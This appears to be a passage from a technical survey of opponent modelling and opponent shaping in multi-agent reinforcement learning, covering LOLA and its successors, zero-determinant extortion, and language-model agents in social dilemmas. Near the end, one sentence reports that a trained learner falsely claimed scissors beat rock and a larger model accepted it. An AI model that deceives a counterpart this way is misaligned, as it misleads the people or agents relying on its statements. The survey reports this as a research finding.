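With three-step learning, blanking removed the agent's whole lead over the plain agent in five of the six rows. Against the greedy forager, blanking left the agent with 1.10 fewer pieces of food in thick fog and 0.48 fewer in thin fog, as one would expect if it relied more on predictions when it could see less. With one-step learning on the sparse map, the agent kept part of its lead against every opponent. Against the greedy forager in thin fog, the lead fell from 1.50 to 0.84. On the dense map in thick fog, the lead barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.53. Most of the benefit there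 came from steadier training.

The drop in performance from blanking the heatmap probably overstates how much the predictions help. The heatmap's values always summed to 1 during training, so an all-zero map both removes information and gives the Q-network an input it has never seen. This may be why the blanked agent often did worse than the plain one.

Memory is a more serious confound. The heatmap summarises up to 50 past views, while the plain agent sees only the current one, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than from predicting goals. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause of the steadier training. They also ran a version in which both agents had a belief map, a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. On the sparse map in thin fog, this cut the modelling agent's average lead over the plain agent from 0.96 to 0.04, partly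 because the modelling agent itself did worse. In thick fog, the lead fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. Predicting the opponent's destination therefore seems to help more than estimating its position alone when the agent can see very little.

### Where the advantage disappears

Once both agents had trained well, the modelling agent led the plain one against the tracker by only 0.12 in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, both well within the variation between seeds. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the opponents' goals. The tracker's destination depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows, whereas a forager's depends on the food it has chosen, which the learner cannot observe directly.

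An evader that already knows it is the target may still benefit from predicting which way the pursuer will come. Against the tracker in thick fog, the modelling agent collected about 0.4 fewer pieces of food when its heatmap was blanked, and Petran and Edelkamp suggest that the heatmap helped it anticipate the tracker's approach. In a pursuit game in *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), giving only the evader an opponent model cut the pursuer's win rate from 47% to 17%.

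The advantage also shrinks where food is dense. Against the greedy forager on the dense map, the modelling agent led the plain agent by at most 0.23 pieces wherever the plain agent reached at least 90% of the game value. An agent that loses the race for one piece has another close by, so knowing the opponent's destination helps little.

All three opponents follow fixed rules, so better information cannot lower the agent's best achievable reward. The open question is how well the agent learns to use that information. The experiments do not show what would happen if the opponent also learned. In earlier trials on a fully visible version of the game, self-play did not converge.

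### Goals compared with other targets of prediction

The case for predicting a goal instead of the next action goes back to Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, an agent works out what goal would have made it act as the other agent did. Its policy network takes in the state, its own goal and a guess at the other's goal. After the other agent moves, the modelling agent does the following:

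1. It runs its own policy network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped.
2. It compares the action the network predicts with the one the other agent took.
3. It adjusts its guess at the goal to make that action more likely, without changing the network's weights. It usually repeats this ten times.
4. It uses the new guess to choose its own next action.

Raileanu and colleagues compared this with an agent that had no model of the other player and with two that predicted the other player's next action. In their cooperative Coin game, each player has a secret colour, and both receive the reward *a*² + *b*² − *c*², where *a* and *b* are the numbers of coins the pair collects in the two players' colours and *c* is the number in a third colour. If the pair collects eight coins, they each earn 32 for a split of 4, 4 and 0, but 16 for a split of 4, 2 and 2.

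The action predictors predicted correctly about half the time, yet they collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's colour. The Self Other-Modeling agent collected more of its partner's colour and earned more. In a competitive game where two players needed some of the same ingredients, it won 75% to 80% of games against each baseline, but an agent that knew its opponent's true goal beat it easily. In a third game, where one player had to hold a door open for the other, the Self Other-Modeling agent took longer to identify the goal and did only slightly better than the action predictors.

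Self Other-Modeling needs a list of possible goals and assumes that others would pursue them the same way the agent itself would. Rabinowitz and colleagues contrasted this assumption with ToMnet's much weaker ones.

Even where an agent can predict an opponent's goal or future state, predicting something else may be more useful. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders, each to predict something different: the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently sees, a future state of the game, or the agent's own future reward. Another network learned how much weight to give each encoder. They compared this method with an agent that had no opponent model and with three earlier methods that had fixed prediction targets.

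No single target worked best everywhere. Future reward was the best target on its own in a foraging game and a predator-prey game, but did poorly in a simple form of poker. Predicting what the opponent saw, including its hidden card, helped more there. The next action was generally a poor target but worked well in simulated football. The mixture matched or beat the earlier methods in nearly every setting. One of those methods, which predicts future states, did worse than using no opponent model in a version of the predator-prey game where the prey could see only nearby predators.

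These experiments also address the memory problem in the foraging study. In foraging, football and predator-prey, the mixture beat a single-encoder agent with memory, the same number of parameters and the same four prediction tasks. When the prey could see every predator, the mixture still beat the agent with no opponent model, but by less. More varied opponents generally widened the gaps between methods, much as theory of mind helped most in negotiations where the situation kept changing.

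### Predicting what others know and believe

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces a game called SymmToM in which agents need to estimate one another's knowledge. Three or four agents each start with some pieces of information. They can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours. An agent earns reward for hearing a new piece or for telling a neighbour something new. It earns a larger reward for returning to its base with every piece, but then forgets whatever it learned from others.

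Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows which pieces of information. When an agent speaks or hears a piece, it marks that piece as known to everyone within range of the speaker. For conversations the agent cannot hear, one version assumes the speakers shared nothing, another assumes each speaker shared the piece the fewest listeners knew, and a third learns to guess what was shared.

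The best of the three versions in each setting earned on average 42% more reward than a recurrent network without a table. The version that learned to guess did no better than the other two. The 42% gain cannot be attributed to theory of mind alone, because the table also records the agent's own knowledge and has the rule about forgetting built in. An agent that knew exactly what everyone else knew earned 127% more reward than one without memory. However, when there were more pieces of information than agents, it did worse than a simple script in which the agents gathered in the centre, recited the pieces in turn, then went to base. Perfect information about others therefore did not ensure that the agent learned a good policy.

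Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used belief prediction as part of the reward itself. During training, their agents maximise

*r* = *r*(task) + *λr*(belief),

where *r*(belief) is minus the average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs, and *λ* sets how much this counts. In their game, two cooperating agents try to stay near a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it is.

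The cooperating agents scored 1.89 without belief prediction and 2.21 when every agent predicted only the facts of the game, such as which landmark was the target. Adding the reward for predicting others' beliefs raised this to 2.76. When the adversary received that extra reward instead, its score improved from −15.17 to −14.01. These gains may not come from better anticipation, because the extra reward also encourages agents to seek situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from one game and five random seeds.

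### Predicting a partner's reasoning

*ToM2Vec* trains an agent built on the language model Qwen3-8B to predict its partner's reasoning. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model that writes out its reasoning before acting. The method takes the model's internal activity at ten points in this text, and the agent learns to produce ten matching vectors from its own view of the game. The agent receives no reward for playing well during training. During play, the agent first generates these vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

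In Overcooked, this raised the average score from 94.7 for the untrained model to 106.7. An agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so predicting them achieved about half of the possible gain. When the agent's partner was GPT-5.4, a stronger model it had never trained with, the improvement averaged 17.3 points. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. In negotiation, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but over 100 negotiations this was not a statistically significant improvement on the untrained model or any other baseline.

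The researchers also asked the Overcooked agents to predict their partner's next action. The untrained model was right 55.3% of the time and the *ToM2Vec* agent 64.0%. A comparison agent that learned to describe its partner's reasoning in words reached 61.3%, but it averaged a game score of only 97.6. It achieved about two-thirds of *ToM2Vec*'s improvement in prediction but only a quarter of its improvement in score, so predicting the next action more accurately explains only part of the higher score.

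## LOLA: anticipating how a co-player will learn

The scripted foragers that Petran and Edelkamp used as opponents did not learn from experience. When a co-player does learn, an agent's policy affects what the co-player learns next. Choosing a policy partly for that effect is called opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017; published at a conference in 2018), with a method called LOLA. Their main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners do badly.

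### Why naive learners end up defecting

A naive learner tries to increase its own reward as if its co-player's policy were fixed. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives −1 in a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one player defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before.

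With these payoffs, defecting always gains a player 1 point in the current round, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 points. Suppose the co-player reacts only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection. Cooperating now loses the player 1 point and gains 0.96 × 2 × (*p* − *q*) points next round, so it is worthwhile only if *p* − *q* is above 0.52. For tit-for-tat, *p* − *q* is 1, so the best response is to cooperate. But learners usually start with random policies, for which *p* and *q* are both around one half. Defection then earns more, and both players gradually learn to defect.

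The two players also have little reason to start reciprocating. Reciprocity benefits a player mainly by changing what the other player learns to do, and a naive learner's gradient omits that effect.

### The derivation

Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) and *V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) be their expected total rewards. The symbol ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to *θ*₁. A naive agent 1 adds *δ*∇₁*V*₁ to its parameters, where *δ* is the step size. A LOLA agent works out its update as follows:

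1. It predicts agent 2's next step, assuming that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size *η*: Δ*θ*₂ = *η*∇₂*V*₂.
2. It takes as its objective its own value after that step, *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂).
3. It approximates this for a small step as *V*₁ + Δ*θ*₂ · ∇₂*V*₁, which equals *V*₁ + *η*(∇₂*V*₂ · ∇₂*V*₁).
4. It differentiates with respect to *θ*₁. Since *θ*₁ affects both factors of the product, the result has three terms:

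∇₁*V*₁ + *η*(∇₁∇₂*V*₁)∇₂*V*₂ + *η*(∇₁∇₂*V*₂)∇₂*V*₁.

The first term is the naive gradient. The second adjusts agent 1's policy to suit the policy agent 2 is about to have. The third is the shaping term, which combines how agent 1's policy alters agent 2's next step with how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes. It pushes agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

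Foerster and colleagues dropped the second term, while Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) kept all three in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Agent 1 assumes a value for the step size *η*, and *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) notes that this need not match the one agent 2 uses.

Zhang and Lesser's gradient lookahead keeps only the first two terms, so it leaves out agent 1's influence on the predicted step. In a zero-sum game, this doesn't change the direction of the correction, because *V*₂ is −*V*₁ and the second and third terms are identical. The two methods' corrections differ in direction only when the agents' interests partly overlap.

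In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2's gradient favours cooperation more strongly if agent 1 rewards it. The shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocating. Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while agents with lookahead alone mostly defected.

### One update with numbers

Letcher and colleagues' tandem game is small enough to calculate by hand. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. Each likes pedalling forwards, but both suffer if the forces do not cancel out. Written as rewards instead of losses, the game is

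*V*₁ = 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)²,  *V*₂ = 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)².

Suppose *x* = *y* = 0.4 and both step sizes are 0.1. Rider 1's naive gradient is 2 − 2(*x* + *y*) = 0.4. Rider 2's is the same, so rider 1 predicts that *y* will rise by 0.04.

Each extra unit of *y* lowers rider 1's gradient by 2, so the responding term is −2 × 0.04 = −0.08. Each extra unit of *x* lowers rider 2's gradient by 2, and rider 1 loses 2(*x* + *y*) = 1.6 for each extra unit of *y*, so the shaping term is 0.1 × (−2) × (−1.6) = 0.32.

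| Rule for rider 1 | Gradient | New *x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.40 | 0.440 |
| Lookahead | 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32 | 0.432 |
| LOLA with all three terms | 0.40 − 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.64 | 0.464 |
| LOLA without the responding term | 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72 | 0.472 |

Rider 1 expects its partner to pedal harder. With lookahead, it responds by increasing its own force less than a naive learner would. With LOLA, it pedals harder so that its partner will learn to ease off.

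### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, first with exact gradients and then with gradients estimated from sampled games. Both games were repeated, and all rewards are averages per round.

| Pair | Gradients | Prisoner's dilemma: reward | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Matching pennies: Nash equilibrium | Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward |
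| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Exact | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive | Estimated | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA | Estimated | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The percentages are probabilities of playing the strategy, not counts of runs. The naive pairs' 20% for tit-for-tat is hard to interpret, because they earned almost exactly what constant defection earns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) instead counted the runs in which a pair earned over 80% of the best joint reward and each agent cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. None of the 20 naive runs met this standard, but all 20 LOLA runs did with tuned settings and a policy that was a simple table of five probabilities.

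In matching pennies, pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents both averaged a reward of 0, as they must in a symmetric zero-sum game. LOLA made play more stable. Naive learners kept swinging between nearly deterministic strategies, while LOLA agents settled close to playing heads and tails with equal probability. Lookahead can also stabilise this game, so the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence for shaping.

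LOLA also helped when only one agent used it. With exact gradients, a LOLA agent received a reward of −1.28 against a naive learner, which received −1.54. Switching from naive learning to LOLA therefore raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 if its co-player was naive, and from −1.54 to −1.04 if its co-player already used LOLA.

Foerster and colleagues then tried second-order LOLA, which assumes that the co-player is a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. Against a LOLA agent, the second-order agent earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent earned, even though only the second-order agent's assumption was correct. They tested only one step size, so this does not show that a better model of a learner is generally useless.

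### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, each averages 0 points.

The policies were recurrent neural networks, so Foerster and colleagues had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. Across 10 training runs, naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents scored more points, and about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour.

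These LOLA agents could read each other's network parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to allow. In another version, each agent fitted a model of its co-player's policy to the actions it had seen, then differentiated through a learning step of that model. This version is the closest LOLA comes to the agent models of earlier experiments. When agents had to infer the policy, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, and much of LOLA's benefit disappeared.

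### Arrogance and Stable Opponent Shaping

The tandem game also shows how LOLA can lower both agents' rewards. Any pair of forces with *x* + *y* = 1 is an equilibrium where both naive gradients are 0. At *x* = *y* = 0.5, both riders earn 0. The responding term is also 0 there, but the shaping term is 0.4, so a LOLA rider increases its force to 0.54.

If the partner is naive and rider 1 then holds still, the partner eases off to 0.492. Rider 1 now earns 0.015 and the partner −0.081, so the shaping has worked. If both riders use LOLA, both move to 0.54 and each earns −0.086. They keep pushing harder until *x* + *y* = 4/3, where they earn an average of −4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each agent pushes, expecting the other to yield.

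Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the shaping term by a number *p* between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step. If the shaping term opposes the lookahead update, *p* shrinks until the combined update points in the same general direction as the lookahead update. *p* also approaches 0 as the naive gradients approach 0, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

Letcher and colleagues proved that agents using their new method converge to a stable fixed point if they start near it and take small enough steps, provided the game's second derivatives meet a technical condition. A stable fixed point is roughly an equilibrium that small disturbances do not push the agents away from. In 300 runs of the tandem game, the new method averaged 0 and LOLA averaged −4/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new method learned tit-for-tat about as reliably as LOLA did.

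### Two LOLA agents that misjudge each other

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is naive, so when two LOLA agents play each other, both assumptions are wrong. Researchers had suspected that this inconsistency caused the arrogance. Repeatedly raising the order of LOLA, with each agent modelling a co-player one order below, can remove the inconsistency. If the updates converge, two agents at the limit predict each other correctly.

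*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) showed that successively higher orders of LOLA may not converge. It measured inconsistency as the gap between an agent's update and the one it would make if it knew the other's learning rule. In the tandem game with an assumed step size of 0.1, going from first-order to sixth-order LOLA cut this gap from 0.08 to 0.000002. With a step size of 1, the same change raised it from 128 to 131,072.

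Consistent LOLA (COLA) avoids the ladder of orders. Two neural networks, *f*₁ and *f*₂, take both agents' current parameters and produce their next updates. Willi and colleagues trained the networks together to satisfy

*f*₁ = *α*∇₁*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + *f*₂),  *f*₂ = *α*∇₂*V*₂(*θ*₁ + *f*₁, *θ*₂),

where *α* is the step size. Each agent's update is then the right shaping step given the other's actual update. In the tandem game, this brought the inconsistency down to practically zero even at a step size of 1.

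In the prisoner's dilemma, every method tested ended in mutual defection when the step size was small. With a large step size, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best total reward, although its networks were noticeably inconsistent. In a bargaining game, player 1 could split $10 evenly or keep $8, and player 2 could reject the uneven offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the even split at a large step size.

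However, COLA did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still move away from stable fixed points in the tandem game, so wrong beliefs about the other agent's learning rule are not the root cause. Letcher and colleagues had pointed to another mismatch, in timing. LOLA assumes agent 2's next step will respond to the parameters agent 1 is about to adopt, but agent 2 cannot see those parameters until the step after.

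### The same policy in different parameters

Two neural networks with different weights can choose every action with the same probabilities. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA may still update such networks to very different policies, because a gradient step measures distance in parameters rather than in behaviour.

They demonstrated this with the five-probability policies for the prisoner's dilemma. They changed the coordinates so that adjusting one parameter moved several probabilities at once, while leaving every policy available. LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with the original coordinates and in none with the new ones. With neural networks, it often failed when cooperation offered only a small advantage.

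This is a particular problem for an agent that must infer its co-player's policy, because it sees the co-player's actions but not its weights. Any network that reproduces those actions is an equally good model, but LOLA's update depends on which one the agent fits.

Proximal LOLA (POLA) measures distance in behaviour instead. Agent 1 looks for new parameters *θ*₁′ that maximise

*V*₁(*θ*₁′, *θ*₂′) − *βD*,

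where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new action probabilities, *β* sets the size of the penalty, and *θ*₂′ is agent 2's policy after a similar step in response to *θ*₁′. Zhao and colleagues proved that the exact solution, when it is unique, does not depend on how either policy is parameterised. Solving for it is usually impractical, so they approximated it with many small gradient steps.

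Agents trained with the approximation learned tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and in most runs with the altered coordinates. When agents used recurrent networks that took in the whole history of the game, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector, while LOLA agents often learned to defect. POLA agents that inferred their co-player's policy from its actions did about as well in this game and slightly worse in the Coin Game. POLA needs a lot of computation because each update can require many simulated games. The agent must also know the rules of the environment to simulate them.

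### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's second derivatives require a lot of computation for large networks. *LOQA* (2024) does not simulate the co-player's parameter update. Instead, it assumes that the co-player prefers actions with higher expected future reward, *Q*. Agent 1's policy affects those values, so agent 1 can shape the co-player's behavior by changing its own policy.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a small change in the ordinary learning rule. An action's advantage *A* is how much more reward it brings than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

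*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* · *S* · *A*₂(*t*),  where *S* = Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over earlier rounds *k*.

*A*₂(*t*) is the co-player's advantage, *γ* discounts older rounds, and *β* sets the strength of shaping. *S* is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1. Suppose *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, and a generous action loses agent 1 half a point (*A*₁ = −0.5) and gains the co-player one point (*A*₂ = 1). If agent 1's last two advantages were both +1, then *S* = 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.04, so the action becomes more likely. If both advantages were −1, the total is −2.04 and the action becomes less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to help co-players after they treat it well and to withhold help after they treat it badly.

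Duque and colleagues proved that under certain conditions LOLA's shaping term also reduces to products of the two agents' advantages. They also proved that their own term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which avoids LOLA's problem in the tandem game. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this does not guarantee that agents will reach a good equilibrium.

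In experiments, the method learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the Coin Game without letting a constant defector exploit it. It also worked in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their agent alongside two agents that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, the copies averaged 1.63 and the best alternative method averaged 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs.

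### Language models in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes the habits of cooperation that language models learn from human text. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves in three games, and all ended up playing greedily. This suggests that language models may need shaping even though they start with cooperative habits.

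One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with its moves relabelled A and B. Another was a negotiation, without messages, over hats, books and balls. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to the claims. They do best by telling the truth and giving every coin to the player who values it more, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round.

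Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment and compared it with naive learners and with agents trained to maximise the pair's total reward. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Naive | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total-reward | Total-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
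| Total-reward | Naive | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Naive | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained for total reward do best together but lose heavily to a greedy co-player. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from cooperation to protect themselves against such co-players. In the negotiation over hats, books and balls, pairs of these agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs.

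To isolate the effect of shaping, Piche and colleagues set *β* to 0 and left the rest of the training unchanged. The average reward over three runs fell from 2.96 to 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 111.4 to 83.5 in the negotiation and from 41.3 to 29.0 in Trust-and-Split. This is good evidence that the shaping term caused the cooperation, but it was not enough by itself. Without practice against older versions of the agent, play in the negotiation became greedy, and with a noisier way of estimating advantages, learning stalled in Trust-and-Split.

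The trained agents also resisted exploitation by a co-player that kept learning. A naive learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, a naive learner learned to take a growing share of the reward. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

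The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires the co-player's advantages, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. During play, the agent doesn't need this access or explicitly predict how its co-player will learn. The anticipation is built into the training rule, through which the agent learns to reciprocate.

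Weis and colleagues object that methods like LOLA hard-code assumptions about how co-players learn, and that these assumptions are often inconsistent when both sides use such methods. An agent can instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes a co-player over many updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this approach to language models.

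## Inferring a co-player during play: how mutual exploitation turned into cooperation

When an agent adapts to its co-player, the co-player can exploit it by choosing which behaviour to reward. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found fixed strategies that do this to claim an unfair share of the reward. A player can use these strategies without modelling its opponent.

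### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

One of Press and Dyson's strategies, based only on the previous round, ensures that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times its opponent's, given the payoffs introduced earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner now cooperates | Change in its cooperation | (Its reward − 1) − 3 × (opponent's reward − 1) |
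| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the new probability minus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or minus 0 if it has just defected. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it. Over a long game the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes average to zero. The last column must then average to zero too, which means that

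extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1),

whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson proved the general result by making a determinant vanish, so they called these zero-determinant strategies. They also proved that remembering more than one round does not help the opponent escape.

If the opponent always defects, both players earn 1 a round. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, it earns 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner about 3.73. Tit-for-tat earns only 1, because it keeps the players' long-run scores equal and, under the equation, scores can be equal only at 1.

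A player that adjusts its strategy to earn more should therefore drift towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5, and in every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every learning path leads to full cooperation.

They contrasted such a player with one that has a theory of mind, meaning it believes the extortioner can change strategy in response. That player might refuse to cooperate in the hope of a fairer offer, even though refusing lowers both players' rewards. But if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing only loses reward. A player who recognises this will cooperate, just as the simple learner does.

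Extortioners do badly against each other. If each demands three times the other's gain, the only scores that satisfy both demands are 1 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that these strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion fares better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living in it.

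### Learning to shape over many updates

LOLA anticipates only a co-player's next few learning steps, and it has to differentiate through them. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, replaced this calculation with trial and error over a longer period. Their method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a larger game, in which each step is an entire episode of the original game:

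1. M-FOS observes both players' current policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
2. The two agents play the episode, and M-FOS receives its reward.
3. The co-player updates its policy with its own learning rule, which M-FOS does not need to know.
4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS adjusts the way it chooses policies so as to raise its total reward over all of them.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS on the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for LOLA, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51 and the learner scored −2.14. LOLA scored −1.30 against the same opponent.

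The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection, and the learner's updates were too small to adapt in time. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy and computes a best response to it. M-FOS earned less against this opponent (−0.71), using policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion, and the opponent did better than the slowly adapting naive learner.

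M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the two earned −1.03 and −1.02. M-FOS agents that trained first against naive learners and then gradually switched to playing each other mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 each.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS, which uses one policy to play and, in larger games, a second network to steer it between episodes. The paper's agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that keeps its hidden state when an episode ends, so it can remember both the current episode and how the co-player has changed since earlier ones. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper scored −0.1 and the naive learner it played against scored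 −2.8, which is close to the largest possible gap.

Shaping helped both players in a gridworld version of the game. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they meet, the mix each has collected sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, whereas Shaper earned 22.44 and its naive co-player 21.49. Shaper did this partly by picking up most of the coins early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left its co-player with mainly "cooperate" coins. Limiting the co-player's options shaped what it learned, so better prediction doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

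Khan and colleagues also tested whether Shaper needs to keep its memory between episodes. In repeated matching pennies with two-round episodes, it earned 0.5 a round with its full memory and 0 when they wiped that memory after every episode. With 100-round episodes, it earned 0.5 either way. A long enough episode can thus contain the information an agent needs to shape its co-player.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

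Exploiting naive learners does not explain why two shapers would cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offered an explanation. Several of them later worked on MUPI. They studied "learning-aware" agents, which see many episodes in a row and can therefore observe their co-players learning. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player −1. Their account has three steps:

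1. A learning-aware agent that meets naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. When two extortioners train against each other, both become more cooperative.
3. Cooperation is robust if agents keep meeting both naive learners and other learning-aware agents.

Press and Dyson's equation gives an intuition for the second step. The best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate more, and here each player faces one. Playing against naive learners pulls the agents away from mutual defection, because it rewards them for cooperating conditionally. A group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in defection. They all changed their policies slowly, so none could observe another learning within its own stretch of experience, and therefore none could discover that its behaviour affected what the others learned.

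The same account explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. After a few imagined steps, the imagined co-player still resembles the real one, which is an extortioner. After many steps, it resembles a naive learner, unlike the real one, so each agent learns only to extort.

Meulemans and colleagues also derived a new learning rule. Naive learners usually update on a batch of *B* games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects how the learner later behaves in all of them. The rule therefore credits each action with

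(1/*B*) × (reward from the rest of the episode in that game + reward from later episodes in all *B* games).

M-FOS's rule gives the current episode too much weight. Meulemans and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with each rule in a mixed group. Agents trained with the new rule extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, even though they weren't told which kind of agent they were facing. With M-FOS's rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

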